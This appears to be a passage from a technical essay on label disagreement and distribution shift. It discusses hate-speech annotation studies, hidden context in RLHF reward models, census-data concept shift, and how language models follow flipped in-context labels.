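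These studies overstate how contentious ordinary text is, because the researchers looked for difficult cases. Davani and colleagues chose half of their comments because they were likely to divide people, and another 40% because they mentioned a group defined by gender, sexual orientation or religion. Lee, Jung and colleagues searched for posts with hateful keywords, yet more than half of their posts got the same label everywhere. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey in eight countries that found strong differences over sexually explicit language. The survey also found general agreement that support for mass murder or human trafficking is very harmful, so one model can satisfy everyone on posts that express such support.

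### Careless errors, real differences and open instructions

Annotators can disagree because someone was careless, because they sincerely judge the text differently, or because the instructions don't fully specify the rule and each person interprets it differently. Careless errors are scattered departures from a single rule, so a majority vote usually removes them. If people sincerely differ, adding annotators only improves the estimate of how many people hold each view. If the instructions are incomplete, the developer can rewrite them.

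To reduce careless errors, researchers often exclude unreliable annotators. Aroyo and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 people in the United States judge the safety of 350 conversations in which users tried to provoke a chatbot. They excluded 19 people for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The other 104 still disagreed a great deal. Such filters can also remove sincere answers, since someone with very permissive views might honestly call every conversation safe. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that separating sincere differences from errors needs more work. They also had people in India and the United States rate 990 conversations, collecting 60 to 70 ratings for each.

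The company's safety experts also judged the 350 conversations, and their label differed from the majority's in 34% of cases. The experts chose "unsafe" where the majority chose "safe" in 30% of cases, and the reverse happened in only 4%. Random errors would probably have been split more evenly. The experts' job includes writing safety guidelines, so they may have been applying a stricter rule.

The pattern of ratings can also help to show why annotators disagree. Carelessness alone would not make people with particular beliefs consistently give lower ratings to anti-Black posts, so much of the disagreement that Sap and colleagues found must reflect real differences in judgement. It is harder to explain the 317 Wikipedia comments that Fortuna and colleagues found labelled "obscene" but not "toxic", even though obscenity was supposed to be a kind of toxicity. The annotators may have been careless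 or may have understood undefined words differently.

Lee, Jung and colleagues looked for likely causes in 400 of the 692 posts on which countries disagreed. They attributed 44.3% of the disagreement to ambiguity, most often sarcasm, and 37.5% to subjective factors such as personal views on divisive topics. Careless annotation and missing information made up the remaining 18%. These figures are rough because two of the researchers inferred the reasons from the posts, and their initial agreement was moderate (kappa 0.56).

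### Recording people's views or enforcing one rule

Röttger and colleagues distinguish two purposes for a labelled dataset. In *descriptive* annotation, annotators give their own opinions and the dataset works like a survey. In *prescriptive* annotation, they apply someone else's rule, whether or not they agree with it. A researcher studying public attitudes needs descriptive labels, while a social network enforcing its content policy needs prescriptive ones.

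In a prescriptive dataset, disagreement between annotators shows that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines have a gap. In a descriptive dataset, disagreement may be what the researcher wants to measure, so low agreement doesn't prove poor quality. Röttger and colleagues argue that most datasets fall between the two. Their creators neither sample enough people to represent a population nor give instructions detailed enough to enforce one rule.

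They tested how much instructions matter by randomly dividing 60 annotators into three groups and giving each group the same 200 tweets:

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

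Detailed guidelines reduced disagreement from 27.5% to 6.3%. A short definition did not help, and annotators who received one seemed to fall back on their own views. This may be why annotators from different countries still disagreed so often in the study by Lee, Jung and colleagues, although all of them had read definitions and examples.

The experiment is small, but it is strong evidence that people can apply a rule consistently when someone spells it out. It doesn't show that they came to agree about what is hateful. If two companies wrote different detailed guidelines, each could get consistent labels that contradicted the other's, just as clinics that follow the ADA can contradict clinics that follow the WHO. Clearer instructions therefore remove disagreement within a dataset, but not concept shift between datasets.

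Guidelines also have limits. Röttger and colleagues note that even long legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation, and that a leaked copy of Facebook's guidelines for moderators ran to 300 pages. Whoever chooses the rule may also overlook the people it affects most. But a written rule is easier to examine and criticize than one that exists only in the annotators' habits.

### What a majority vote hides

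Most datasets keep only one label per text, usually the majority's. Suppose that 30% of people find a certain kind of joke hateful and 70% don't. The majority of a randomly chosen panel of five would label such a joke hateful about 16% of the time, and the majority of a panel of 25 only about 2% of the time. The minority's view therefore looks like occasional labelling errors when panels are small and almost disappears when they are larger, even though 30% of people hold it.

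A model trained on these labels will learn the majority's rule, as with the pooled glucose records. The problem is worse here, because once the dataset's creators have discarded the individual votes, nobody can measure the error for each group. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, lists datasets that avoid this by publishing each person's rating with details such as age, country or religion. Developers can then train a model to predict the whole distribution of opinions, or each group's opinion separately.

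### Hidden context in preference data

Chatbot developers often collect comparisons instead of labels. An annotator sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. A reward model learns from many such choices to score answers, and the developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what happens when the choices depend on *hidden context*, meaning information that affects the annotator's choice but is not part of the reward model's input. It can be the annotator's identity, the instructions or the annotator's mood. The usual reward model assumes that each answer a has a single score u(a), and that the probability of an annotator preferring a to b is:

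P(a preferred to b) = exp(u(a)) / [exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b))]

With hidden context there may be no single set of scores that fits the data. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that training then ranks the answers by their Borda count, named after a voting rule:

Borda count of a = the average of P(a preferred to b) over all answers b

The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of answers is equally common. Training adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted average win rate matches its actual average win rate in the data, apart from the effect of a small penalty on large scores. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking the answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by actual win rate.

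Suppose that a chatbot can give a blunt answer, a cautious answer or a refusal. 60% of annotators judge by helpfulness and prefer blunt to cautious and cautious to refusal. The other 40% judge by harmlessness and prefer cautious to refusal and refusal to blunt. The pooled comparisons are:

| Answer | Preferred to blunt | Preferred to cautious | Preferred to refusal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
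| Blunt | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Cautious | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The cautious answer gets the highest score, even though 60% of annotators like the blunt one best. The best-fitting scores imply that 58% of annotators prefer the cautious answer to the blunt one, but only 40% do. If the developer had left out the refusal, which is nobody's favourite, the blunt answer would have won 60% to 40%. Pooled preferences therefore don't always follow the majority, and the ranking can depend on which other answers the annotators saw.

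Annotators can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% pretended to prefer a refusal to a cautious answer, the averages would be 60% for the blunt answer, 50% for the refusal and 40% for the cautious answer, so their favourite would win.

Comparisons also don't record how much an answer matters to someone. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that mentioning the grants takes 1 point of benefit from each of 80 richer students and gives 50 points to each of 20 poorer students. The average effect is a gain of 9.2 points, but the students would vote 80 to 20 against mentioning the grants. If the poorer students gained only 2 points each, the vote would be the same, but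 the average effect would be a loss of 0.4 points. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always use such comparisons to rank answers by average benefit, however many comparisons it receives.

They also tested pooling on a public dataset from Anthropic. Annotators had chosen the more helpful and honest answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful answer in the other half. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together. They then measured how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful behaviour.

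| Training comparisons | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with annotators about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model mixed the two rules because nothing in its input indicated which one an annotator had used. As a partial remedy, the researchers trained models that give each answer a range of possible scores. The ranges were wider for the pooled data, which showed that relevant information was missing. Ranking answers by the low end of their range penalizes any answer that might be very bad under either rule. In the better version, this reduced harmful choices to 13.4%, while agreement about helpfulness fell only slightly, to 66.2%. This method can detect a conflict and avoid its worst results, but it can't determine which rule a particular user wants.

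### Whose judgements do language models match?

Lee, Jung and colleagues tested GPT-4, a leading model in 2023, on their five-country dataset. It agreed with the American labels on 80.6% of posts and with Singapore's on 74.7%. The two error rates add up to 44.7%, but no two countries' labels differed on more than 26% of posts. GPT-4 must therefore have disagreed with both countries' labels on at least 9% of posts, and a better model could have avoided those errors. Noisier labels from Singapore don't fully explain GPT-4's lower agreement with them, because on posts where all of a country's annotators agreed, it still matched 95% of the American labels and only 87% of Singapore's.

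A model's labels may match one demographic group's more closely than another's for reasons other than the group's identity. Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, examined about 220,000 annotations from five datasets of offensive language. Annotators' race affected how closely models' labels matched theirs, but not consistently across datasets. The difficulty of the text, the annotators' sensitivity to offence and the agreement within each group explained more of the variation than demographic traits did.

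More recent models still differ from people in systematic ways. *StereoTales* (2026) had language models produce stereotyped associations, then asked the same models and 247 people in Britain to rate how harmful these were. The models' average ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.64. On average, the models' ratings were only about 0.11 points lower on the five-point scale, but the gap varied greatly with the social attribute involved. The models also gave the highest rating about a third as often as people did.

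Google's models were more lenient overall and most of OpenAI's were harsher, but American, European and Chinese models otherwise had much the same pattern of gaps. The models also disagreed with each other less than the human raters did. A developer who replaced a human panel with several models would therefore get more consistent ratings, but would miss part of the human disagreement and repeat the same gaps. All the human raters were in Britain, so the study can't show whether the models would match people elsewhere better or worse.

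*Rating the Raters* (2026), which evaluates language models as annotators of hate speech, warns that the task may not transfer well even when the models appear highly accurate on some benchmarks. Such a benchmark measures a model's agreement with the people who labelled it, under the instructions they received.

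## When is an apparent change of rule really missing information?

The pooled reward model mixed up two rules because its input did not include the annotators' instructions. Missing information can also make a rule seem to change when it is the same everywhere.

Suppose that a model predicts whether people earn more than $50,000 a year from their age, education, occupation and working hours. Take 1,000 people in each of two regions who are identical on all of these. Some speak English well and some don't, but nobody recorded this. The invented table shows how many earn more than $50,000:

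| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Speak English well | 540 of 900 (60%) | 180 of 300 (60%) |
| Do not speak English well | 20 of 100 (20%) | 140 of 700 (20%) |
| Everyone | 560 of 1,000 (56%) | 320 of 1,000 (32%) |

Within each of the first two rows, the chance of a high income is the same in both regions. A model that doesn't know who speaks English well has only the bottom row, where the chance falls from 56% to 32%. Its best guess for the same input therefore changes from "above $50,000" to "below". If C stands for the missing variable, then:

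P(Y|X) = the sum over all values c of P(Y|X, C = c) × P(C = c|X)

Only the second factor differs between the regions, so whether P(Y|X) has changed depends on what X includes. By the first section's test, no rule has changed, because someone who moved from A to B would have the same chance of a high income as before.

A model trained in region A without the language variable is wrong about 44% of these people in A and 68% in B. More records from A would only make its estimate of 56% more precise. Pooling equal numbers from both regions gives an estimate of 44%, which is right for neither. If the model's inputs also include whether each person speaks English well, it can use the same rule in both regions, with an error of 38% in A and 26% in B. Without the variable, even a separate model for each region could do no better than 44% in A and 32% in B.

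Pooling data from different settings can also reverse a relationship, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. Suppose workers in an expensive city have about five years of experience and high pay, while those in a cheap town have about 20 years and low pay. Pay rises with experience in both places, but a straight line through the pooled records slopes downwards. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect in simulated data from several settings, where a hidden variable influenced both the input and the outcome. Linear regression learned a trend in the wrong direction, and methods designed to work in new settings behaved similarly. Adding summary statistics of each setting's inputs, such as their average and spread, corrected the direction. Adding a variable related to the hidden one improved the predictions further.

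The missing variable does not have to be a cause of the outcome. Reddy and colleagues use this to explain an earlier finding, on 16 tabular datasets, that models given every available variable did better in new settings than models given only the likely causes. They also point out that a change in one hidden variable can alter P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) at once.

### Splitting a drop in accuracy into two parts

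To find out whether missing variables matter in practice, researchers first need to know how much of a model's loss comes from changes in P(Y|X). *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) presents a method for measuring this, which compares the model's error on the same inputs under source labels and under target labels.

Suppose a model has these error rates for three age groups:

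| Age group | Share of source | Share of target | Error in the source | Error in the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 50% | 0% | 10% | unknown |
| Middle-aged | 50% | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Old | 0% | 50% | unknown | 40% |

The average error is 15% in the source and 35% in the target. Only middle-aged people occur in both, so they are the shared inputs. The method splits the increase of 20 points into three steps:

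1. Going from all source inputs to the shared ones, with source labels, raises the error from 15% to 20%. These 5 points are due to a change in the inputs.
2. Going from source labels to target labels on the shared inputs raises it from 20% to 30%. These 10 points are due to a change in P(Y|X).
3. Going from the shared inputs to all target inputs, with target labels, raises it from 30% to 40% for old people, and so to 35% on average. These 5 points are again due to a change in the inputs.

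The inputs must overlap because of the two unknown entries. The source has no old people, so nobody can measure how the model would do on them with source labels. If the settings had no age group in common, the second step would be impossible. The overlap also limits what the result means. The method counts all of the third step as a change in the inputs, but some of the model's trouble with old people could come from a different relationship between their inputs and labels.

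Real inputs have many variables and rarely divide so neatly. If a(x) is how common input x is in the source and b(x) how common it is in the target, Cai and colleagues give each input a weight proportional to:

a(x) b(x) / (a(x) + b(x))

The weight is high only for inputs that are common in both settings. To estimate it, a developer trains a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. With equal numbers of source and target cases, each source case gets a weight proportional to the probability that it came from the target, and each target case a weight proportional to the probability that it came from the source. Cases that clearly belong to one setting therefore get little weight. The method needs some labelled target cases, but fewer than training a new model would require.

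The method does not show why P(Y|X) changed. A missing variable, label shift and a new labelling rule can all contribute to the second step.

### How common are changes in P(Y|X) in tables?

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied this method to five datasets. Three came from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs, and the others covered traffic accidents and taxi trips. The researchers trained 22 kinds of model in more than 86,000 configurations. They examined seven changes of setting in detail:

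| Prediction task | Source → target | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share of drop due to P(Y∣X) | R² between source and target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moved home in the past year | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi trip over 30 minutes | New York City → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
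| Severe traffic accident | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income above $50,000 | mostly younger → mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The drops are for XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees. The researchers created the last shift by changing the mix of ages, because so few of the natural shifts were mainly changes in the inputs.

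They report that, of 169 source–target pairs in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points, 87.2% lost more accuracy to changes in P(Y|X) than to changes in the inputs. In 70.2%, changes in P(Y|X) accounted for over 60% of the loss. The paper's introduction gives 80% instead of 87.2%, as do Namkoong's slides about this work, *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*. The 87.2% figure is better to quote because it is defined more exactly.

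The number 169 is less certain. The six natural settings have 50, 50, 3, 50, 13 and 3 possible targets, which add up to 169 before anyone excludes the pairs with small drops. Also, no whole number of pairs out of 169 gives 87.2%, since 147 would be 87.0% and 148 would be 87.6%. The percentages therefore probably describe a smaller group of pairs, such as a group of 94, which would fit both.

Liu and colleagues published a revision in August 2025 under a new title, covering 172 pairs from eight datasets, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations. They again found that changes in P(Y|X) were the most common kind of shift. This is good evidence about census and traffic data, though the original pairs were not independent. For example, all 50 income pairs had California as the source, so anything unusual about California would have affected all of them.

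### Why source accuracy becomes a poor guide

The last column of the table shows how well a straight line predicts a model's target accuracy from its source accuracy. An R² of 1 is a perfect fit, and 0 means the line is useless. The fit was good for the two shifts that came mostly from the inputs and poor for most of the others. But R² didn't always fall as the share of loss from P(Y|X) rose, since both were higher for the taxi data than for the accident data.

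A poor fit matters to developers because they usually choose the model with the best source accuracy. If P(Y|X) has changed, that model may have learned the source's relationships most exactly, including those that no longer hold. A poor fit also prevents developers from measuring effective robustness. The ranking of the algorithms varied a lot across shifts, and none was consistently more robust than the rest. Tree-based methods had competitive target accuracy in six of the seven settings, but they lost as much accuracy as other methods did.

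Gardner and colleagues found a much stronger relationship between source and target accuracy, a correlation of 0.81 across their 15 tabular tasks. The two results are compatible because some tasks are easier than others in both source and target. This produces a correlation across tasks even if source accuracy does little to predict which model will do best on a particular task.

### California to Puerto Rico

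The income task shows how a missing variable can explain part of a change in P(Y|X). Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on 20,000 people in California and tested it in Puerto Rico, where its accuracy fell from 81.7% to 71.4%. To find which people accounted for the drop, they trained one model on Californian labels and another on Puerto Rican labels, weighting both towards the inputs the two places share. They then used a small decision tree to describe where the two models' predictions differed most.

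The difference was largest for college graduates in fields such as management, business and education. These jobs often require good communication, and Spanish is the main language in Puerto Rico, so the researchers suspected that language was the missing variable. The income dataset did not include it, but the Census Bureau had asked people in its survey how well they spoke English. With this answer as an extra input, accuracy fell only 2.1 points, from 81.8% to 79.7%. (The charts in the conference version show slightly different accuracies, which imply drops of 9.6 points without the extra input and 1.8 with it.) The classifier still learned only from Californian labels. The extra input improved target accuracy for all the algorithms.

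However, a small drop does not mean the classifier was good. In the full dataset, 58.9% of the Californians and 89.4% of the Puerto Ricans earned less than $50,000. If the test sample had the same proportions, predicting "below $50,000" for everyone in Puerto Rico would have been wrong 10.6% of the time. The classifier was wrong 28.6% of the time without the language variable and 20.3% of the time with it.

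The difference in frequencies also raises doubts about the explanation, because part of the change in P(Y|X) could be due to label shift. For these frequencies, the Bayes correction would raise the cut-off for predicting a high income from a probability of 50% to about 85%. Knowing that someone speaks little English may have had a similar effect by lowering the predicted incomes of most Puerto Ricans. The experiment shows that the variable helps, but not that language causes the difference in incomes. A Spanish-speaking manager may well have different prospects in San Juan than in Los Angeles.

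The same variable, English proficiency, brought no significant improvement in South Dakota, although accuracy there had dropped by 9.9 points and 65% of the drop was due to changes in P(Y|X). English proficiency is an unlikely explanation for the difference between California and South Dakota, so a developer would have to find another variable, and may have to investigate each new target separately.

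### More varied cases or more informative variables

Developers can add rows (more cases) or columns (more facts about each case) to a table. Cai and colleagues compared the two by creating three problems in census data, where the task was to predict whether someone had a job.

| Problem with the source data | Main cause according to the method | Remedy | Target accuracy before | Target accuracy after |
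|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education not recorded | P(Y∣X) differs | add education | 61% | 70% |
| Nobody older than 25 | inputs missing from the source | add people of all ages | 66% | 73% |
| Too many people aged 25 or under | difficult inputs more common in the target | give older people more weight | 69% | 80% |

In the top row, the source was West Virginia and the target was Maryland, where people tend to have more education. Surveying more West Virginians, however varied, would not have helped without a question about education. In the middle row, adding another variable would have helped little, because the training data included no one over 25. The researchers knew the right remedy in advance because they had created the problems. With natural data, a developer who finds a change in P(Y|X) still has to guess which variable is missing.

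Large pretraining datasets mainly add rows, meaning more examples. Namkoong observes that larger training sets have made image classifiers more robust when new algorithms have not, but argues that data are expensive and developers need to know which data to collect.

A new column also helps only if the training data includes rows with the relevant values. In the invented example, the model could learn the prospects of people who speak little English because region A had 100 of them. If region A had none, the column would contain the same value for everyone, and the model could not learn what a different value means. A model trained in California could use the variable in Puerto Rico because California has many residents who speak little English.

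This is also the practical difference between a missing variable and a new labelling rule. In principle, a developer can always treat the rule as a missing variable by adding a column that names each clinic's guideline. But every record from the ADA clinic has the same value in that column, so the model can't learn anything about the WHO rule from it. Records from both kinds of clinic would help if each one named the guideline.

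Many real tasks combine both problems. Reddy and colleagues give the example of predicting who receives food stamps, US government help with buying food, when states have different eligibility rules. Income, savings and family size may all be missing from the data, and recording them would improve predictions in every state. But two households with identical finances could still get different decisions in different states. The developer then needs the other state's rules or, as the next section discusses, some labels made under them.

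### Do images and text contain everything the model needs?

Liu and colleagues suggest that changes in P(Y|X) are less likely in vision and language, because the pixels or words usually contain most of the information needed to predict the label. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) likewise argues that people label images consistently, while tables often lack important variables. Neither argument is based on a comparison of images, text and tables, and all five datasets in Liu and colleagues' original study were tables.

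The argument is convincing for photographs of everyday objects, because an annotator who labels a picture "cat" has seen only the picture, and the model receives the same information. A census table has only a few numbers about a person's working life, but the employer who sets that person's salary knows far more.

The exception Liu and colleagues allow is severe label noise, but images and text can also lack information when the labels are accurate. For example, a report of "decreased edema" compares a new X-ray with an earlier one, so a model that receives only the new X-ray lacks a variable, as the income classifier did.

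The missing information can also be the standard the annotators applied. Nationality explained only a little of the disagreement over the hate-speech posts labelled in five countries, and the annotators' instructions would probably be a more informative extra input.

A model can also create an apparent change of rule by discarding information that its input contains. Cai and colleagues tested this with a network that classified land use in satellite images. The training images dated from before 2013 and the target images from 2016 or later, with a different mix of regions. They compared ordinary training with DANN, a method that matches the representations of training and target images. DANN reduced the loss due to changes in the distribution of the representation, Z, but greatly increased the loss due to changes in P(Y|Z), and it did no better on the target images than ordinary training.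 One possible reason is that the matching removed clues to the region and year, which are needed to classify the images correctly if the same visual features indicate different land uses in different places or periods.

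## How many new labels does a pretrained model need after the rule changes?

A developer who doesn't know another state's rules for food stamps can still collect some decisions made under them, and pretraining may reduce how many are needed. General data can't show which rule a new setting follows, but they can give a model features that let it learn the rule from few labelled examples. The classifier that learned hair colour from 64 portraits is an example, although the rule had not changed in that case.

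### What good features leave to learn

Suppose that the correct rule is one of N candidates and that the labels contain no errors. The developer labels n randomly chosen cases and keeps any rule that fits them all. A rule that is wrong on more than a share ε of cases has a chance of at most (1 − ε)^n of fitting, which is less than e^(−εn). The chance that any of the N candidates is this bad and still fits is therefore below N e^(−εn). To keep it below δ, it is enough to have:

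n ≥ [ln N + ln(1/δ)] / ε

If a rule consists of k numbers with 1,000 possible values each, ln N is about 6.9k. About 200 labels are then enough for an error of at most 5% with 95% confidence when k is 1, and about 142,000 when k is 1,024. If pretraining has produced a feature that measures the cardiothoracic ratio, the model has only one number to learn at a hospital with a different cut-off for an enlarged heart. A model that started from raw pixels would also have to learn how to measure that ratio.

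These are guarantees for the worst case, and real models often need far fewer labels, partly because they start from a reasonable guess. Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift*, give the best way to combine such a guess with new labels in linear regression. When there is one input variable and it always equals 1, their formula becomes:

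estimate = (nȳ/σ² + μ/s²) / (n/σ² + 1/s²)

Here ȳ is the average of the n new labels, and σ² is the variance of their noise. The rules seen in pretraining had an average of μ and a variance of s². The estimate is halfway between μ and ȳ when n = σ²/s². If σ² is 1, this takes 100 labels when the earlier rules hardly varied (s² = 0.01), but only one when s² is 1. A model pretrained on many different rules should therefore need fewer labels to move its estimate away from the usual rule.

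### Thirty-two labels from another state

*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a few new labels help on American census data. The models predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, whether they had moved home in the past year, and whether people on low incomes had public health insurance. The researchers trained each model on data from one state and tested it on data from another, which gave 2,550 pairs of states per task and 7,650 in all. They compared 22 algorithms and 261,000 configurations.

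The paper's own method writes each row of the table as text, in the form "The [feature name] is [value]". A language model turns this text into 4,096 numbers, called an embedding, and a small neural network learns to predict the label from them. Training updates only the small network, so it takes little compute.

The embeddings alone gave inconsistent results. Zeng and colleagues looked at the 500 pairs in each task with the largest changes in P(Y|X), measured by Cai and colleagues' method. Compared with the same kind of network on the original columns, embeddings raised the F1 score (averaged over the two classes) by 2.4 points for income and 9.9 points for moving home, but lowered it for public insurance.

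Fine-tuning the small network on 32 labels from the target state then improved the insurance predictions by an average of 1.2 points across all pairs and 5.4 points across the worst 500. As expected, new labels helped most where P(Y|X) had changed most. Some of this change is probably true concept shift, because states set their own eligibility limits for Medicaid, the main public insurance for people on low incomes. Missing variables could account for the rest.

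The main summary measure is the "fraction best":

fraction best = pairs in which the method wins by more than 1 point / pairs in which any method wins by more than 1 point

| Task | Embeddings without fine-tuning | Embeddings after fine-tuning on 32 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 85% | 86% |
| Moved home | 78% | 86% |
| Public insurance | 45% | 56% |

This measure leaves out every pair in which the two best methods are close. If only 100 of the 2,550 pairs had a clear winner and the method won 85 of them, its score would be 85%, although it was clearly best in about 3% of all pairs. The score also doesn't reflect how far a win exceeds 1 point. Fine-tuning can change which pairs count, so the two columns may describe different sets of pairs.

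The fine-tuned version used 64 target labels in total, 32 for fine-tuning and another 32 to choose settings such as the learning rate. The version without fine-tuning also used 32 to choose settings. The fine-tuned version beat XGBoost by 2.2 points on the worst insurance pairs, but XGBoost had only the 32 labels for choosing settings. The researchers also compared using all 64 labels to choose settings with using half for that and half for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning clearly helped for moving home and public insurance, but made only a marginal difference for income. The 32 labels for choosing settings were also half positive and half negative. If one person in five is positive, a developer would have to label about 80 random people to find 16 positive ones.

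Zeng and colleagues suggest that embeddings lower the joint error λ in Ben-David and colleagues' bound, but they did not measure this. An embedding of a row adds no facts about the person to those in the row, so it can't resolve the conflict when two states label identical rows differently. It may instead place similar people close together, so that each new label corrects the predictions for many of them.

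The researchers also tried adding Wikipedia text about each state's economy, which helped on some tasks and hurt performance on others. Each network had trained on data from a single state, so the text was the same for every training example.

### Examples that contradict the usual labels

A developer can give a language model the new labels in the prompt instead of fine-tuning it. Researchers test whether the model follows these labels by flipping them. The prompt shows glowing film reviews labelled "negative" and scathing ones labelled "positive", followed by a new review to classify. This is an extreme concept shift because the old and new rules disagree on every input.

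Wei and colleagues (2023) ran this test in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, using 16 examples per label. They scored the answers against the usual labels, so a model that followed the new rule perfectly would get 0%. Small models hardly changed their answers. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with ordinary labels to 22.5% with flipped labels, so it followed the new rule 77.5% of the time. The original GPT-3 models fell only to the level of guessing.

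Instruction tuning made models worse at following flipped labels. The accuracy of Google's PaLM fell to as low as 31% with flipped labels, but the instruction-tuned versions stayed at or above chance. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes fine-tuning a model on tasks whose label words have been replaced by arbitrary symbols. This restored the ability to follow flipped labels, although the training included none. This fits the formula above, since the symbols force a model to learn the meaning of the labels from each prompt.

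More recent results suggest that much smaller models can now follow flipped labels, at least in part. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They measured the margin, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of the label demonstrated in the prompt to that of the other label. With flipped labels, the margin rose with model size across this range, although Wei and colleagues had found such behaviour only in large models. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all the models tested, including two with only 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters, learned flipped labels on tasks that required understanding a given text.

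Krishna Kumar (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, after testing eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, but this rate would be zero for any model because it counts only predictions that match both the usual label and its flipped version, which is impossible. Given eight flipped examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct followed the new labels for about 52% of film reviews. One flipped example lowered its accuracy on the usual labels by 5 to 10 points and eight lowered it by more than 40, so with more examples it might have followed the new labels more often. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that a model did switch to flipped labels for financial news, but needed many more examples than it did to adopt a persona.

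None of these tests included the leading models of 2026. Since the ability grew with model size in the tests by Wei and colleagues and by Gao and Gao, those models probably have it too.

The same ability makes models more vulnerable to bad labels. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) found that flipping some labels in a prompt hurt larger models more than smaller ones. A model that readily picks up a new rule from examples may also pick up any mistakes in them.

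### New names and new boundaries

Flipping the labels changes the names of the two groups but not which inputs belong together. Gao and Gao's analysis of three models with three to four billion parameters shows that the models use this grouping. At each label in the prompt, the model stores the label's identity and the class of the sentence before it. When it reaches the new sentence, about 90 attention heads, components that copy information between positions in the text, find the stored classes that match and copy their labels. Replacing one example's sentence with one from the other class, while keeping its label, lowered the margin by 2.87, compared with a change of only 0.08 when the replacement came from the same class.

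In the flipped-label tests, the examples attached labels to classes that the model could already distinguish. Changing from the ADA's rule to WHO's instead moves patients with readings of 100 to 109 into the other class. A language model may be able to infer the new cut-off from examples, but these tests don't show how many it would need.

They also make every example informative, whereas two real rules may agree on most cases. A developer who knows where the rules disagree can choose the disputed cases, but these most informative examples may all have the same label. Under the WHO rule, for example, every patient between 100 and 109 is normal.

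*In-Context Fixation* by Liu (2026) shows the effect of such a prompt on six models with up to 8 billion parameters, which had to tell descriptions of dogs from descriptions of cats after seeing eight labelled examples. When all eight were labelled "cat", accuracy on dogs was 12% or less for every model. Qwen3-8B classified 86% of dogs correctly after balanced examples, 42% when seven of the eight examples were cats, and none when all eight were. Instruction tuning, which these models lacked, can reduce the effect. A developer who puts patients from the disputed band in a prompt should therefore add some with readings such as 115, labelled "prediabetic".

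Examples also work best when the model already has the necessary skill. For *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) edited images to contradict what models learn in training, such as by giving a peacock three legs. Sixteen examples raised the accuracy of a Qwen3-VL model with 235 billion parameters by 27.2 points on edited images and 2.9 points on ordinary ones. The examples made the model rely more on the image and less on its training. They did not change the rule, because the correct answer was always what the image showed. Smaller models gained less. On counting, the hardest of the five tasks, the large model gained 29.4 points on edited images but lost 6.3 on ordinary ones, which the researchers attribute to weak counting ability.

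### Prompting or fine-tuning?

For a developer with more than a few labels, fine-tuning is often the better choice. Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, compared the options on 23 reasoning tasks. Their results for Gemma-2 9B, an open model from Google, were:

| Method | Accuracy with 30 labels | Accuracy with about 150 labels |
|---|---|---|
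| Examples in the prompt | 57.1% | 56.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 52.8% | 69.7% |
| Fine-tuning on prompts that contain examples | 68.7% | 78.7% |

Prompting was slightly better than ordinary fine-tuning at 30 labels but did not improve with more labels. Combining the two worked best throughout. None of these tasks involves a rule change, so the numbers may not apply when the rule changes.

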